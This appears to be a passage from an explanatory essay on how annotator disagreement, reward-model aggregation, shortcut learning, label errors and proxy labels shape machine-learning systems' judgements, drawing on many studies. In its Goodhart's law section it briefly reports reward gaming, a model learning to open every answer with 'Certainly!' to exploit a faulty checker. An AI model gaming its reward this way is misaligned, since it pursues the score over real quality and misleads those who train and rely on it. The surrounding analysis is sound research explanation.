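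*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) found that how often annotators agree with the majority label can vary a lot between social groups. Whoever recruits the annotators therefore has some influence over which opinions are treated as correct. The paper recommends publishing each annotator's labels, so that other researchers can at least see the disagreement that majority voting removes.

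### Predicting the split

A developer can also train a model on the disagreement itself. Muhumuza and colleagues tried training on the proportion of annotators who chose each label, and then tried a model with a separate output for each of 106 annotators. Neither method improved accuracy on disputed posts, but accuracy still meant matching the majority, so it didn't measure how well a model predicted that a minority would disagree. Both methods did reduce average confidence in wrong answers at the boundary between hate speech and offensiveness, from 71% to 65% with proportions and to 50% with separate outputs. However, the separate outputs also lowered accuracy on disputed posts with the majority label "offensive" from 45% to 25%.

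The Learning with Disagreements competition tests more directly whether models can predict people's differing judgements. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 15 teams on four datasets, which cover sarcasm, irony, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one statement follows from another. Teams could predict the split of opinion on each item, each annotator's label, or both.

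On the irony dataset, the winning system's predictions of how people's labels would split were nearly a fifth closer to the real splits than those of a baseline that gave every item the same split. Predicting each person's label was harder. The winner got 28.9% of these labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label, and no other system clearly beat that guess. On the dataset about whether one statement follows from another, the best system got 12.4% wrong and the baseline 34.5%, but only four people had labelled that dataset, and the system also used their written explanations.

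The overall winner put as many of an annotator's earlier labels as possible into a language model's prompt. These examples helped a great deal, while demographic details such as age and gender added almost nothing, though some smaller models did benefit from nationality and ethnicity. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't show whether a system could predict a new annotator's judgements.

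Training on problems with one right answer may make models worse at predicting how people disagree. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with verifiable rewards to models built from the same pretrained model but trained on human preferences. On items that strongly divided annotators, the models trained with verifiable rewards predicted the split better in only 18% of comparisons. Asking the other models to reason step by step usually improved their predictions, so reasoning itself wasn't the problem. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the cause remains uncertain because the two kinds differ in more than their reward.

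A reward can also target the split. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, had a model give a label, an explanation and a confidence. Part of its reward was

1 − |model's confidence in the label − share of annotators who chose it|

If three of five annotators find a post offensive, answering "offensive" with 60% confidence gets a score of 1, and answering with 100% confidence gets 0.6. Lu and colleagues report that their method reduced overconfidence on borderline cases without making the labels less accurate.

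These methods replace a disputed question with a well-defined one. People may never agree on whether a post is offensive, but a survey can establish what share of a given group finds it offensive. A moderator who knows the exact share still has to decide whether to remove the post.

### How a reward model pools preferences

Chatbot training runs into the same problem when people compare answers. A reward model gives each answer a score, and the standard formula turns two scores into a probability:

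P(a preferred to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

where u(a) is the score of answer a. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the recorded comparisons as well as possible. The formula has no term for who made each comparison.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people want different things, the scores rank answers by their Borda count, an old voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average share of wins against the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of answers is equally likely to come up.

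Suppose that 60% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks B first, so reinforcement learning pushes the chatbot towards B, even though A would beat either of the others in a majority vote.

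B comes first because everyone prefers it to C. If the developer had never included C, A would have beaten B by 60 to 40, so the outcome can depend on which losing answers people see. The rule also gives people a reason to lie. If the 60% claim that their order is A, C, B, then A's average stays at 60%, C's rises to 50%, B's falls to 40%, and A wins.

B is a reasonable compromise, because nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of people rank A last. But a developer who uses the standard formula adopts the rule that picks B, perhaps without meaning to. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of training on preferences amounts to a rule for making collective decisions.

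Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Suppose that reading about the grants lowers the benefit by one point for 80% of users and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%. The average effect is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = +3.2, but users reject the information in 80% of comparisons, so the reward model gives it a low score.

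Missing context is part of the problem, since a chatbot that knew a student's family income could tell the right students. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that without such context, no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Developers could ask people how strongly they feel, but that would give the most influence to people with extreme preferences and to those who exaggerate.

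Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. They tested it on data in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, but the data didn't show which criterion each annotator had used. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving one. Judging answers by the bottom of their range cut this to 13%, while accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to harmless requests fell only from 68% to 66%.

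### How alike are the answers?

Reinforcement learning can remove variety even when the scores are fair. If 60% of readers like one kind of metaphor best and 40% like another, a model gets the highest average score by always writing the first kind, not by writing it 60% of the time.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar models' answers are to requests with no single right answer. They collected 26,070 such requests from real users and had 25 models answer 100 of them, 50 times each. A program converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its content, and two answers with similar lists got a similarity score close to 1. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth,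 two models in the Qwen family both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores need a fairer comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so the program can give them a high similarity score even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. But nobody has measured how similar people's answers to these requests would be.

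When Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 newer models write 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. This concentration is plain without any similarity score. People might well think of rivers too, and time was among the least varied of the 12 topics tested. Changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, so users can get some variety back without waiting for developers to retrain the models.

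Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers. Scores from reward models and judge models correlated less strongly with the average human rating on the answers that people disagreed about most. Some of this drop is probably statistical, because heavily disputed answers tend to have similar averages. For example, an answer with equal numbers of ratings from 1 to 5 averages 3. When the averages are close together, errors of the usual size lower the correlation more.

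The weakness still matters for training, because if people like two answers equally on average but the reward model scores one higher, training will favour that one. This could be one cause of the sameness, although Jiang and colleagues didn't establish what causes it.

### Imitating novelists

People disagree about what makes literary writing good, so AI should do badly at it if it can meet only standards that everyone agrees on. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with graduates of leading US creative writing programmes. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of award-winning authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Readers then chose between a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which.

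In the first round, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini had only instructions and examples. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage. (The first-round percentages follow from the odds ratios in the study.)

| Readers | Question | Instructions and examples | Fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|---|
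| 28 trained writers | Closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| 28 trained writers | Better written? | 27% | 58% |
| 516 general readers | Closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |
| 516 general readers | Better written? | 57% | 70% |

After fine-tuning, the trained writers reversed their preference and favored the AI passages. General readers, who had already preferred the AI passages for quality, now did so by a wider margin. The median cost of fine-tuning and producing the text was $81 per author.

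General readers barely agreed with one another about quality. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Among general readers, kappa was 0.08 in the first round and 0.12 in the second. With so little agreement, a 57% majority is a poor basis for calling either passage better. Among the trained writers, kappa was 0.41 and 0.67, so taste is much less disputed within some groups than others.

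The result is good evidence that AI can meet a standard nobody has written down. But fine-tuning also made the task better defined. An author's books contain many examples of one person's taste, and learning to predict the next word in them requires no agreement among readers. The passages were also short, and the prompts gave detailed instructions about content. However, the models were GPT-4o and others of its generation, so current models may need less help.

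### What to do with the disagreement

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, gives the example of a resident who asks a chatbot whether the city should expand car-free streets. In this example, half the population wants a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions and 20% want no change.

The chatbot could report the spread of views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes presenting every reasonable position from giving each answer as often as the population does. The first requires somebody to decide which positions are reasonable. *POW* (2025) found that most of the language models it audited could not or would not argue for authoritarian positions, or for economically right-wing but socially liberal views. Covering more viewpoints doesn't guarantee balance either. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026)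 cites research in which broader coverage was associated with somewhat lower political neutrality.

Matching the overall proportions can hide serious errors. If 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group favour an option, overall support is 50%. As Wu and Bodhwani show, a model that swaps the two groups' levels of support still predicts the overall figure exactly.

Alternatively, the chatbot could adapt to the user, for example by prioritising access if the resident has limited mobility. This works best when the user states the priority. If the chatbot infers it from the user's age or nationality, it may rely on a stereotype. The results on irony and sarcasm suggest that a person's past judgements are a better guide than demographics, but using those judgements means keeping a record of people's opinions. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) raises a similar privacy concern about modelling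 individual annotators. Adapting also can't settle a shared decision, such as whether to allow cars on a street, because neighbours with different priorities may get different answers.

When one decision has to cover everyone, somebody must choose a rule for combining preferences. Majority votes between pairs of options would have picked A over B in the earlier example, even though A was the last choice of 40% of people. Such votes can also fail to produce an overall winner, because each option may lose to another. If a third of people rank the options A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

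Another rule gives more weight to the people most affected. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) describes a model that identifies which group a statement may target and predicts how members of that group would rate it. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend recruiting annotators from targeted groups, but warn that reading abuse about one's own community all day is psychologically harmful, so these annotators would need proper pay, warnings and support.

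Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to the majority's, so that the system flags anything that one of these groups considers unsafe. This would catch harms that most annotators overlook. But the added rules can only make the system stricter, and people also disagree about what is harmless. If a group considered African American English offensive, as some of Sap and colleagues' participants did, the system would flag ordinary posts by Black users.

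## How do training data decide what a model treats as relevant?

Even when everyone agrees on a label, the label doesn't show which part of the example makes it correct. A photo labelled "cow" contains a cow, but also grass, sky and faint traces left by the camera. Training selects features only by whether they lower the model's loss, so the model will use any of these that help predict the label.

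### Cows on grass

Suppose a developer trains a model to tell cows from camels, using equal numbers of each. The background matches the label in 95% of the photos, with cows on grass and camels on sand. The animal's visible shape matches the label in only 90%, because some animals are far away or half hidden. A model that uses only the background has a loss of about 0.20, and one that uses only shape has a loss of about 0.33, if each model's confidence matches its accuracy. Training reduces loss, so it favors the background.

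A model could also use both clues. If their errors are independent, it gets the lowest loss (0.12) by being 99% confident when the clues agree and 68% confident in the animal the background suggests when they don't. So even this model always picks the animal that matches the background.

Suppose people use the model in a place where the background matches the label only half the time. Both models that use the background fall to 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, while the shape rule would have stayed at 90%. As with the loan model tested only on approved borrowers, testing on held-back examples would not have revealed the problem, and more photos from the same collection wouldn't help.

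*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on new data from the same source as the training data but fails on data from elsewhere. One of its examples is a model that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from some hospitals but badly in X-rays from new ones. The model had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to use how common pneumonia was there to make its prediction. Animals take shortcuts too. Rats that seemed to distinguish subtle colour differences in a maze were telling the colours apart by the smell of the paint.

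### Several rules with the same score

The background was the better clue in the cow photos, but in other cases several rules fit the training data equally well. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network on pictures of stars and moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but when position no longer matched the category, it did no better than random guessing (50%). Shape, position and the number of white pixels all fit the training data, and nothing in the data showed which one the researchers intended.

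In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call training underspecified when it can produce many models that have equally good test scores but may behave differently in use. They trained the ResNet-50 image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, changing only the random starting point. On ordinary test photos, accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points between models. On heavily pixelated photos, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's score on ordinary photos did little to predict its score on pixelated ones, so a developer who chose the model with the best test score would be leaving its accuracy on pixelated photos largely to chance.

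D'Amour and colleagues also trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. All the versions did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with people's ratings. The researchers then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. Some versions relied on gender much more than others. The correlation between these preferences and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions.

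Newer results for language models are more reassuring. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 training runs of small models and found them highly consistent, apart from a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models with different starting points became more alike again late in training, while smaller ones didn't, and that agreement was weaker on rare words. But D'Amour and colleagues' models also looked alike until they were tested on unusual inputs. Training a leading model 50 times to check for such hidden differences would be enormously expensive.

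### Answering without the picture

Tests that ask questions about images show that shortcuts persist in large models. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six such tests. Four leading models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. They also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. Without seeing the X-rays, this model beat radiologists by more than 10% on new questions from the same test.

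This shows that a high score on these tests is weak evidence that a model can read an X-ray. It doesn't prove that models ignore images when they have them. A question may give the patient's age and symptoms, which a doctor would use too.

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 175 questions that clinicians had judged impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, while guessing would score 20%. Replacing the four wrong options with options from unrelated questions lowered its score without images to 20%, so the original wrong options must have been helping it, perhaps because its training data included similar questions. For another 40 questions, the researchers swapped the image for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, though some of the new images may have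 been harder to interpret.

*CounterCount* rules out that explanation by testing people on the same images. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures, each with a normal version and an altered one, such as a rabbit with four ears. They asked people and 16 models to count the ears, legs or wheels:

| | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
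| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

The models gave the usual number in 77% of their errors on altered pictures. Warning them that some pictures were altered raised their average accuracy by only 4.3 points. Letting four of the models reason before answering raised those four models' average accuracy by 3.8 points. The study didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

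Rabbits almost always have two ears, so recalling that number instead of counting the ears in an image adds very little to a model's training loss. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) formalizes this argument. If the question alone predicts the answer almost as well as the question and image together, a model that ignores the image has nearly the lowest possible loss. More data of the same kind can't distinguish that model from one that uses the image.

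The paper also points out that images are never missing from the training data, so models get no practice at noticing when one is. However, *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) found that a structured prompt enabled strong models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 to detect missing or unrelated images reliably, though many weaker models still failed.

### Habits from small batches of text

Language models pick up similar habits from the examples that developers use to turn them into assistants. These examples come in batches, each meant to teach one behaviour. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, an open model with public training data. One batch included about 250 questions containing false claims about inventions, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, with answers that corrected them. After training, Tülu 3 also denied that Benjamin Franklin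 had invented the lightning rod, because questions in that form had nearly always called for a denial in the training data.

To confirm the cause, Murray and colleagues retrained the model with different mixtures of examples. Removing some of the false claims reduced the mistaken denials, and so did adding questions about true inventions. Every version still rejected more than 90% of false claims.

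The wording of a request can have the same effect. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's training data, and 85% of them came from a single batch of programming problems. After training, Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded requests with code that nobody had asked for. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, 2025) found that several models, including GPT-4o, associated certain sentence structures with certain subjects, sometimes regardless of what the sentence meant.

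Commercial models make mistakes of this kind too. When Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it said this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. They used a program to search for such failures, so their results don't show how often ordinary users encounter them. The commercial models' training data isn't public, so the researchers could trace causes only in Tülu 3.

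### Wrong labels

If annotators repeat a mistake, a model can learn it. For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a program to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets, then had people check the flagged examples. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. In ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use for testing, they found 2,916 errors among 50,000 photos, or 5.8%. The true rates are probably higher, because nobody checked the labels that the program hadn't flagged.

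Correcting the labels in ImageNet did not change how models ranked overall. But on the mislabelled photos, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the correct labels less often. Larger models are better at learning patterns, including the patterns in annotators' mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that if mislabelled photos were 6% more prevalent, the small model ResNet-18 would be more accurate than the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. A developer who had only the original labels would not know that the smaller model was more accurate.

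Test sets for language models also contain errors, partly because developers build new tests from old ones and copy the errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a method for finding them. Of the questions the method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

How much these errors matter depends on the test. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found that correcting errors in a test of writing database queries substantially changed the ranking of agents. In *BenchMarker* (2026), removing badly written questions from 12 tests moved models by at most two places out of ten, and removing questions with shortcuts didn't change the ranking.

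### Rare subjects and data cascades

A subject that makes up 0.1% of the training examples has little influence on the average loss. A model could get all of those examples wrong and lose only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. Test data often has few examples of the same subject, so the weakness is hard to measure. D'Amour and colleagues studied a model that identifies skin conditions and found that its accuracy on some skin types varied between training runs. For one of the darker skin types, they had only 109 test photos out of about 4,000, too few for a reliable conclusion.

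For languages with few speakers, even the test may be unreliable, because developers sometimes use machine translation to produce it. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports flawed questions in Icelandic tests but doesn't measure how they affect the ranking of models. A poor score in Icelandic might therefore reflect a weak model, a bad translation or both. (Other gaps have different causes, such as outcomes that nobody recorded or text that developers removed on purpose.)

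Problems with data can go unnoticed until late in a project. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people in India, the United States, and East and West Africa building AI for uses such as cancer detection and suicide prevention. They use the term "data cascade" for a data problem that causes growing harm at later stages. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one, and 45.3% two or more in a single project.

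In one example, developers trained models on very clean images to detect eye disease. Once deployed, the models failed when the images had small specks of dust on them. Sambasivan and colleagues found participants partly through professional networks and personal contacts, so the 92% isn't an estimate for AI projects in general. They judged most of the cascades avoidable and blamed them on a culture that rewards people for building models and treats work on data as a chore.

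### Does scale remove shortcuts?

A larger model trained on the same cow photos would still learn to use the background, because model size doesn't change which clues predict the label. A larger collection would help only if a higher share of its cows were away from grass.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models that match images with text. In one test, the models had to tell city cars from country vehicles such as pickups. The background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, could both be misleading. Each model's score was its accuracy on the combination of car, background and object it handled worst. In a second test, the models had to identify hair colour, and gender was the only misleading clue.

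The table shows how strongly each factor correlated with performance. A correlation of 1 would mean that models with more of that factor always ranked higher, and 0 would mean no consistent relationship.

| | Ordinary ImageNet accuracy | One misleading clue | Two misleading clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of model | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Large models often differ from small ones in more than size, so the researchers also made 26 comparisons in which only size changed. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of them, but on the car test it did better in 12 and worse in 13.

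Sarridis and colleagues also argue that carefully selecting training data makes models more robust. Models trained on one curated collection of about two billion examples averaged 78.7% on the car test, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. They attribute the whole gap to curation, but that claim is too strong, because models trained on two other curated collections of similar size averaged 62.8% and 49.7% in the same study. The kind of curation evidently matters, and differences between the models may matter too.

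The largest model in this study had 3.6 billion weights, so the results may not apply to the leading chatbots. Scale can make models much more robust, but no study here shows that scale alone removes shortcuts. In CounterCount, larger models in most families did better on altered pictures, although Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna scored below the best open models. D'Amour and colleagues tested a larger image classifier trained on far more photos. It scored 55.5% on pixelated photos, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50, but its copies still varied much more on these photos than on ordinary ones.

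### Breaking the link

One way to make a model rely less on the background is to reweight the training data. Suppose 950 of 1,000 cow and camel photos have the expected background. If each of the other 50 counts 19 times, the two groups have equal weight. The background then matches the label only half the time, while shape still matches it 90% of the time, so training favours shape.

Wrong labels make reweighting less effective. Suppose 2% of the labels are wrong. Of the 950 photos with the expected background, 19 then look like exceptions, such as a cow on grass labelled "camel". One of the 50 real exceptions is also mislabelled and no longer looks like an exception. That leaves 68 apparent exceptions, of which 28% are labelling errors, and reweighting multiplies the influence of those errors too. It therefore makes sense to correct the labels of the apparent exceptions before reweighting.

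Another approach keeps the trained model unchanged and alters its inputs. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) use a second model to rewrite a text so that the misleading clue changes, then average the original model's predictions across the versions. In the cow example, the model that uses both clues gives "cow" a probability of 32% when a clearly visible cow stands on sand and 99% when the background is changed to grass. The average is 66%, so the answer is now correct. But a model that had learned only the background would give 5% and 95%, which average to 50%, so the method can't recover a clue that the model never learned. In Matton and colleagues' experiments, the method performed nearly as well as fine-tuning on balanced data.

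Researchers can also use altered inputs to improve the tests themselves. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, found that models averaged 62.6% on medical questions with images and 54.0% without them. In many questions, the correct option was longer or more specific than the others. When the researchers rewrote 306 of these to remove the difference, accuracy fell by 6.6 points. They then assembled 1,000 questions with fewer shortcuts, on which models scored only 5.2% without the images. That is well below what guessing would normally achieve, probably because the selection favoured questions that models had failed without the image. A new model might therefore score higher without being any better at using images.

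These methods require somebody to know what the shortcut is, but some shortcuts are invisible. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found that image models use traces of the camera and of file compression. These traces can be linked to what a photo shows. For example, football photos tend to have longer focal lengths than photos of plots of land. To test whether such links cause models to rely on the traces, the researchers compressed each category of training photo differently and varied how consistently they did so. The stronger the link between category and compression, the better the models did on test photos compressed in the same way. When the link was strong, the models did worse on the original test photos.

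Choosing training photos to weaken the natural link between camera settings and subjects generally made models less sensitive to the camera and better at recognising what was in the picture. Randomly blurring training photos, changing their colours and turning some grey also made models much less sensitive to both the camera and compression. Stojnić and colleagues found that correcting for one kind of camera or compression trace often made models rely less on others, so developers may not have to identify every shortcut before reducing it.

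## How do the choices of a system's makers shape its judgements?

A system's makers decide what it will predict and which data it will learn from. They also hire and instruct the annotators and, for a chatbot, set out the values it should follow. Even sensible choices can have unintended effects. For example, a model may learn to recognise cows by the grass around them.

### Costs in place of needs

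Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find suitable patients. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used model at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The model calculated each patient's risk score from the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified the top 3% for the programme and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

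The model didn't use race as an input. Yet at the cutoff for the top 3% of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The cause was the label the manufacturer chose. Insurance claims don't record how much care a person needs, so the manufacturer had trained the model to predict how much the person's care would cost. The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, the following year's costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Poverty can make it hard to reach a doctor even with insurance, and Obermeyer and colleagues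 also point to discrimination and distrust. Care costs little when a patient goes without treatment, whatever the reason, so a model that predicts costs accurately will underestimate how ill such patients are.

To measure the gap, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In this simulation, which did not involve retraining the model, the Black share of the top group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

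The researchers also trained three new models with the same inputs and the same method, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model scored highest:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
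| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Cost was an understandable choice, since the programme exists partly to save money and much of the industry also used it. When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. A label that combined health and cost then reduced the bias by 84%.

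Doctors had the final say on most patients, but they corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score.

The number of chronic conditions is a proxy too. People who rarely see a doctor will have fewer recorded diagnoses, so even the corrected label may understate their need. The sickest patients also aren't necessarily the ones the programme would help most, although hospitals assume they are.

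Makers also choose the inputs, and extra inputs can do harm when the label is biased. If people who live near a hospital visit it more often, their address helps to predict costs but is a poor guide to their health. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) revisits the health-care case to study this choice. Leaving out race isn't always fairer. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024), a model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half that this model rated as higher risk, compared with 74.4% when the model used race.

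### From a vague aim to a column of data

Choosing a label is part of what data scientists call problem formulation, which means turning a vague aim into something a model can predict from the available data. Samir Passi and Solon Barocas studied this process at a company that sold car dealers the names of people with poor credit who wanted car loans. SiliconANGLE's *Trust but verify* (2019) retells the case. The company wanted to offer better leads, meaning people who would repay a loan despite a mixed credit history, but its staff disagreed about what a good lead was and what counted as a high credit score. The data scientists couldn't get the data to match credit ratings to individuals, so they settled for two categories, good risks and bad ones. Dealers would never consider anyone in the bad-risk category, which defeated the purpose of finding good customers whom a credit score would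 miss.

A better proxy can make a large difference. SiliconANGLE describes a team that built a video recommender from the titles people clicked on most. The results were disappointing because many videos had misleading or badly written titles. When the team counted 30-second views instead of clicks, its measure of the recommendations' value rose by 400% to 500%.

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) compare what the makers of eight systems want to know with what the systems predict. Four of them are:

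| System | What its makers want to know | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, used in bail decisions | Risk of releasing a defendant before trial | Another arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Whether a child is being mistreated | Placement in foster care, or several referrals, within two years |
| Navigate, used by colleges | Whether a student will drop out | Varies by college, such as enrolment the following autumn |
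| Facebook's suicide prediction | Risk of suicide | Whether someone assessed the person as at high risk |

Each of these proxies depends partly on what an institution does. For example, police make more arrests where they patrol more. If a city then sends extra officers to the areas with the most arrests, the next year's data will seem to confirm that it chose the right areas. Facebook's model predicts an assessor's opinion, so it can't correct mistakes that assessors make consistently.

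Checking for a bad proxy doesn't always take a huge dataset. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) reports a method that detected the bias in the cost label from 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available. The method still needs someone to suggest a better label to compare with cost. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) offers questions for developers to discuss when they decide whether to build such an algorithm.

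### Goodhart's law

A proxy can work well until people start to rely on it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

This can happen without any cheating. Suppose a test score is the sum of ability and luck, which are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally. People who score 20 points above average are then, on average, only 10 points above average in ability, and those who score 40 points above are only 20 above. An employer that sets a higher cutoff therefore selects people who have more ability on average, but who were also luckier on the test.

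People also change their behaviour to suit the measure. Wang and colleagues describe job applicants who fill their CVs with words from the advertisement, and borrowers who open store credit cards to raise their credit scores. One question in COMPAS is whether the defendant agrees that some people need to be beaten up to send them a message, and the safer answer is easy to guess. American transplant officials once considered giving kidneys to the patients whom a model predicted would gain the most years of life. They rejected the plan partly because it gave people with failing kidneys less incentive to look after them, since patients whose kidneys failed young would have had a better chance of a transplant.

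Reinforcement learning puts the same pressure on a proxy. In one case, a model learned to begin every answer with "Certainly!" because its checker was faulty. When a system scores people, publishing how the score works helps them challenge mistakes, but it also helps them game the score, and those with the most time and knowledge benefit most.

### Should models decide about individuals?

Wang and colleagues use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that predict a person's future with machine learning and base a decision about that person on the prediction. One example is a college that admits applicants according to their predicted first-year grades. The term doesn't cover a model trained to copy a college's admissions officers, because that model imitates past decisions rather than predicting an outcome.

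They raise seven objections to such systems, including bad proxies and gaming. A third is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A model might correctly predict that two students will leave college, but extra tutoring would help the one with poor grades and not the one who is moving to another city. A fourth is that some predictions are poor. COMPAS, which had access to 137 inputs, was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and only slightly more accurate than a model with two inputs. The remaining objections are distribution shift, the difficulty of appealing against a decision, and errors that fall unequally on different groups.

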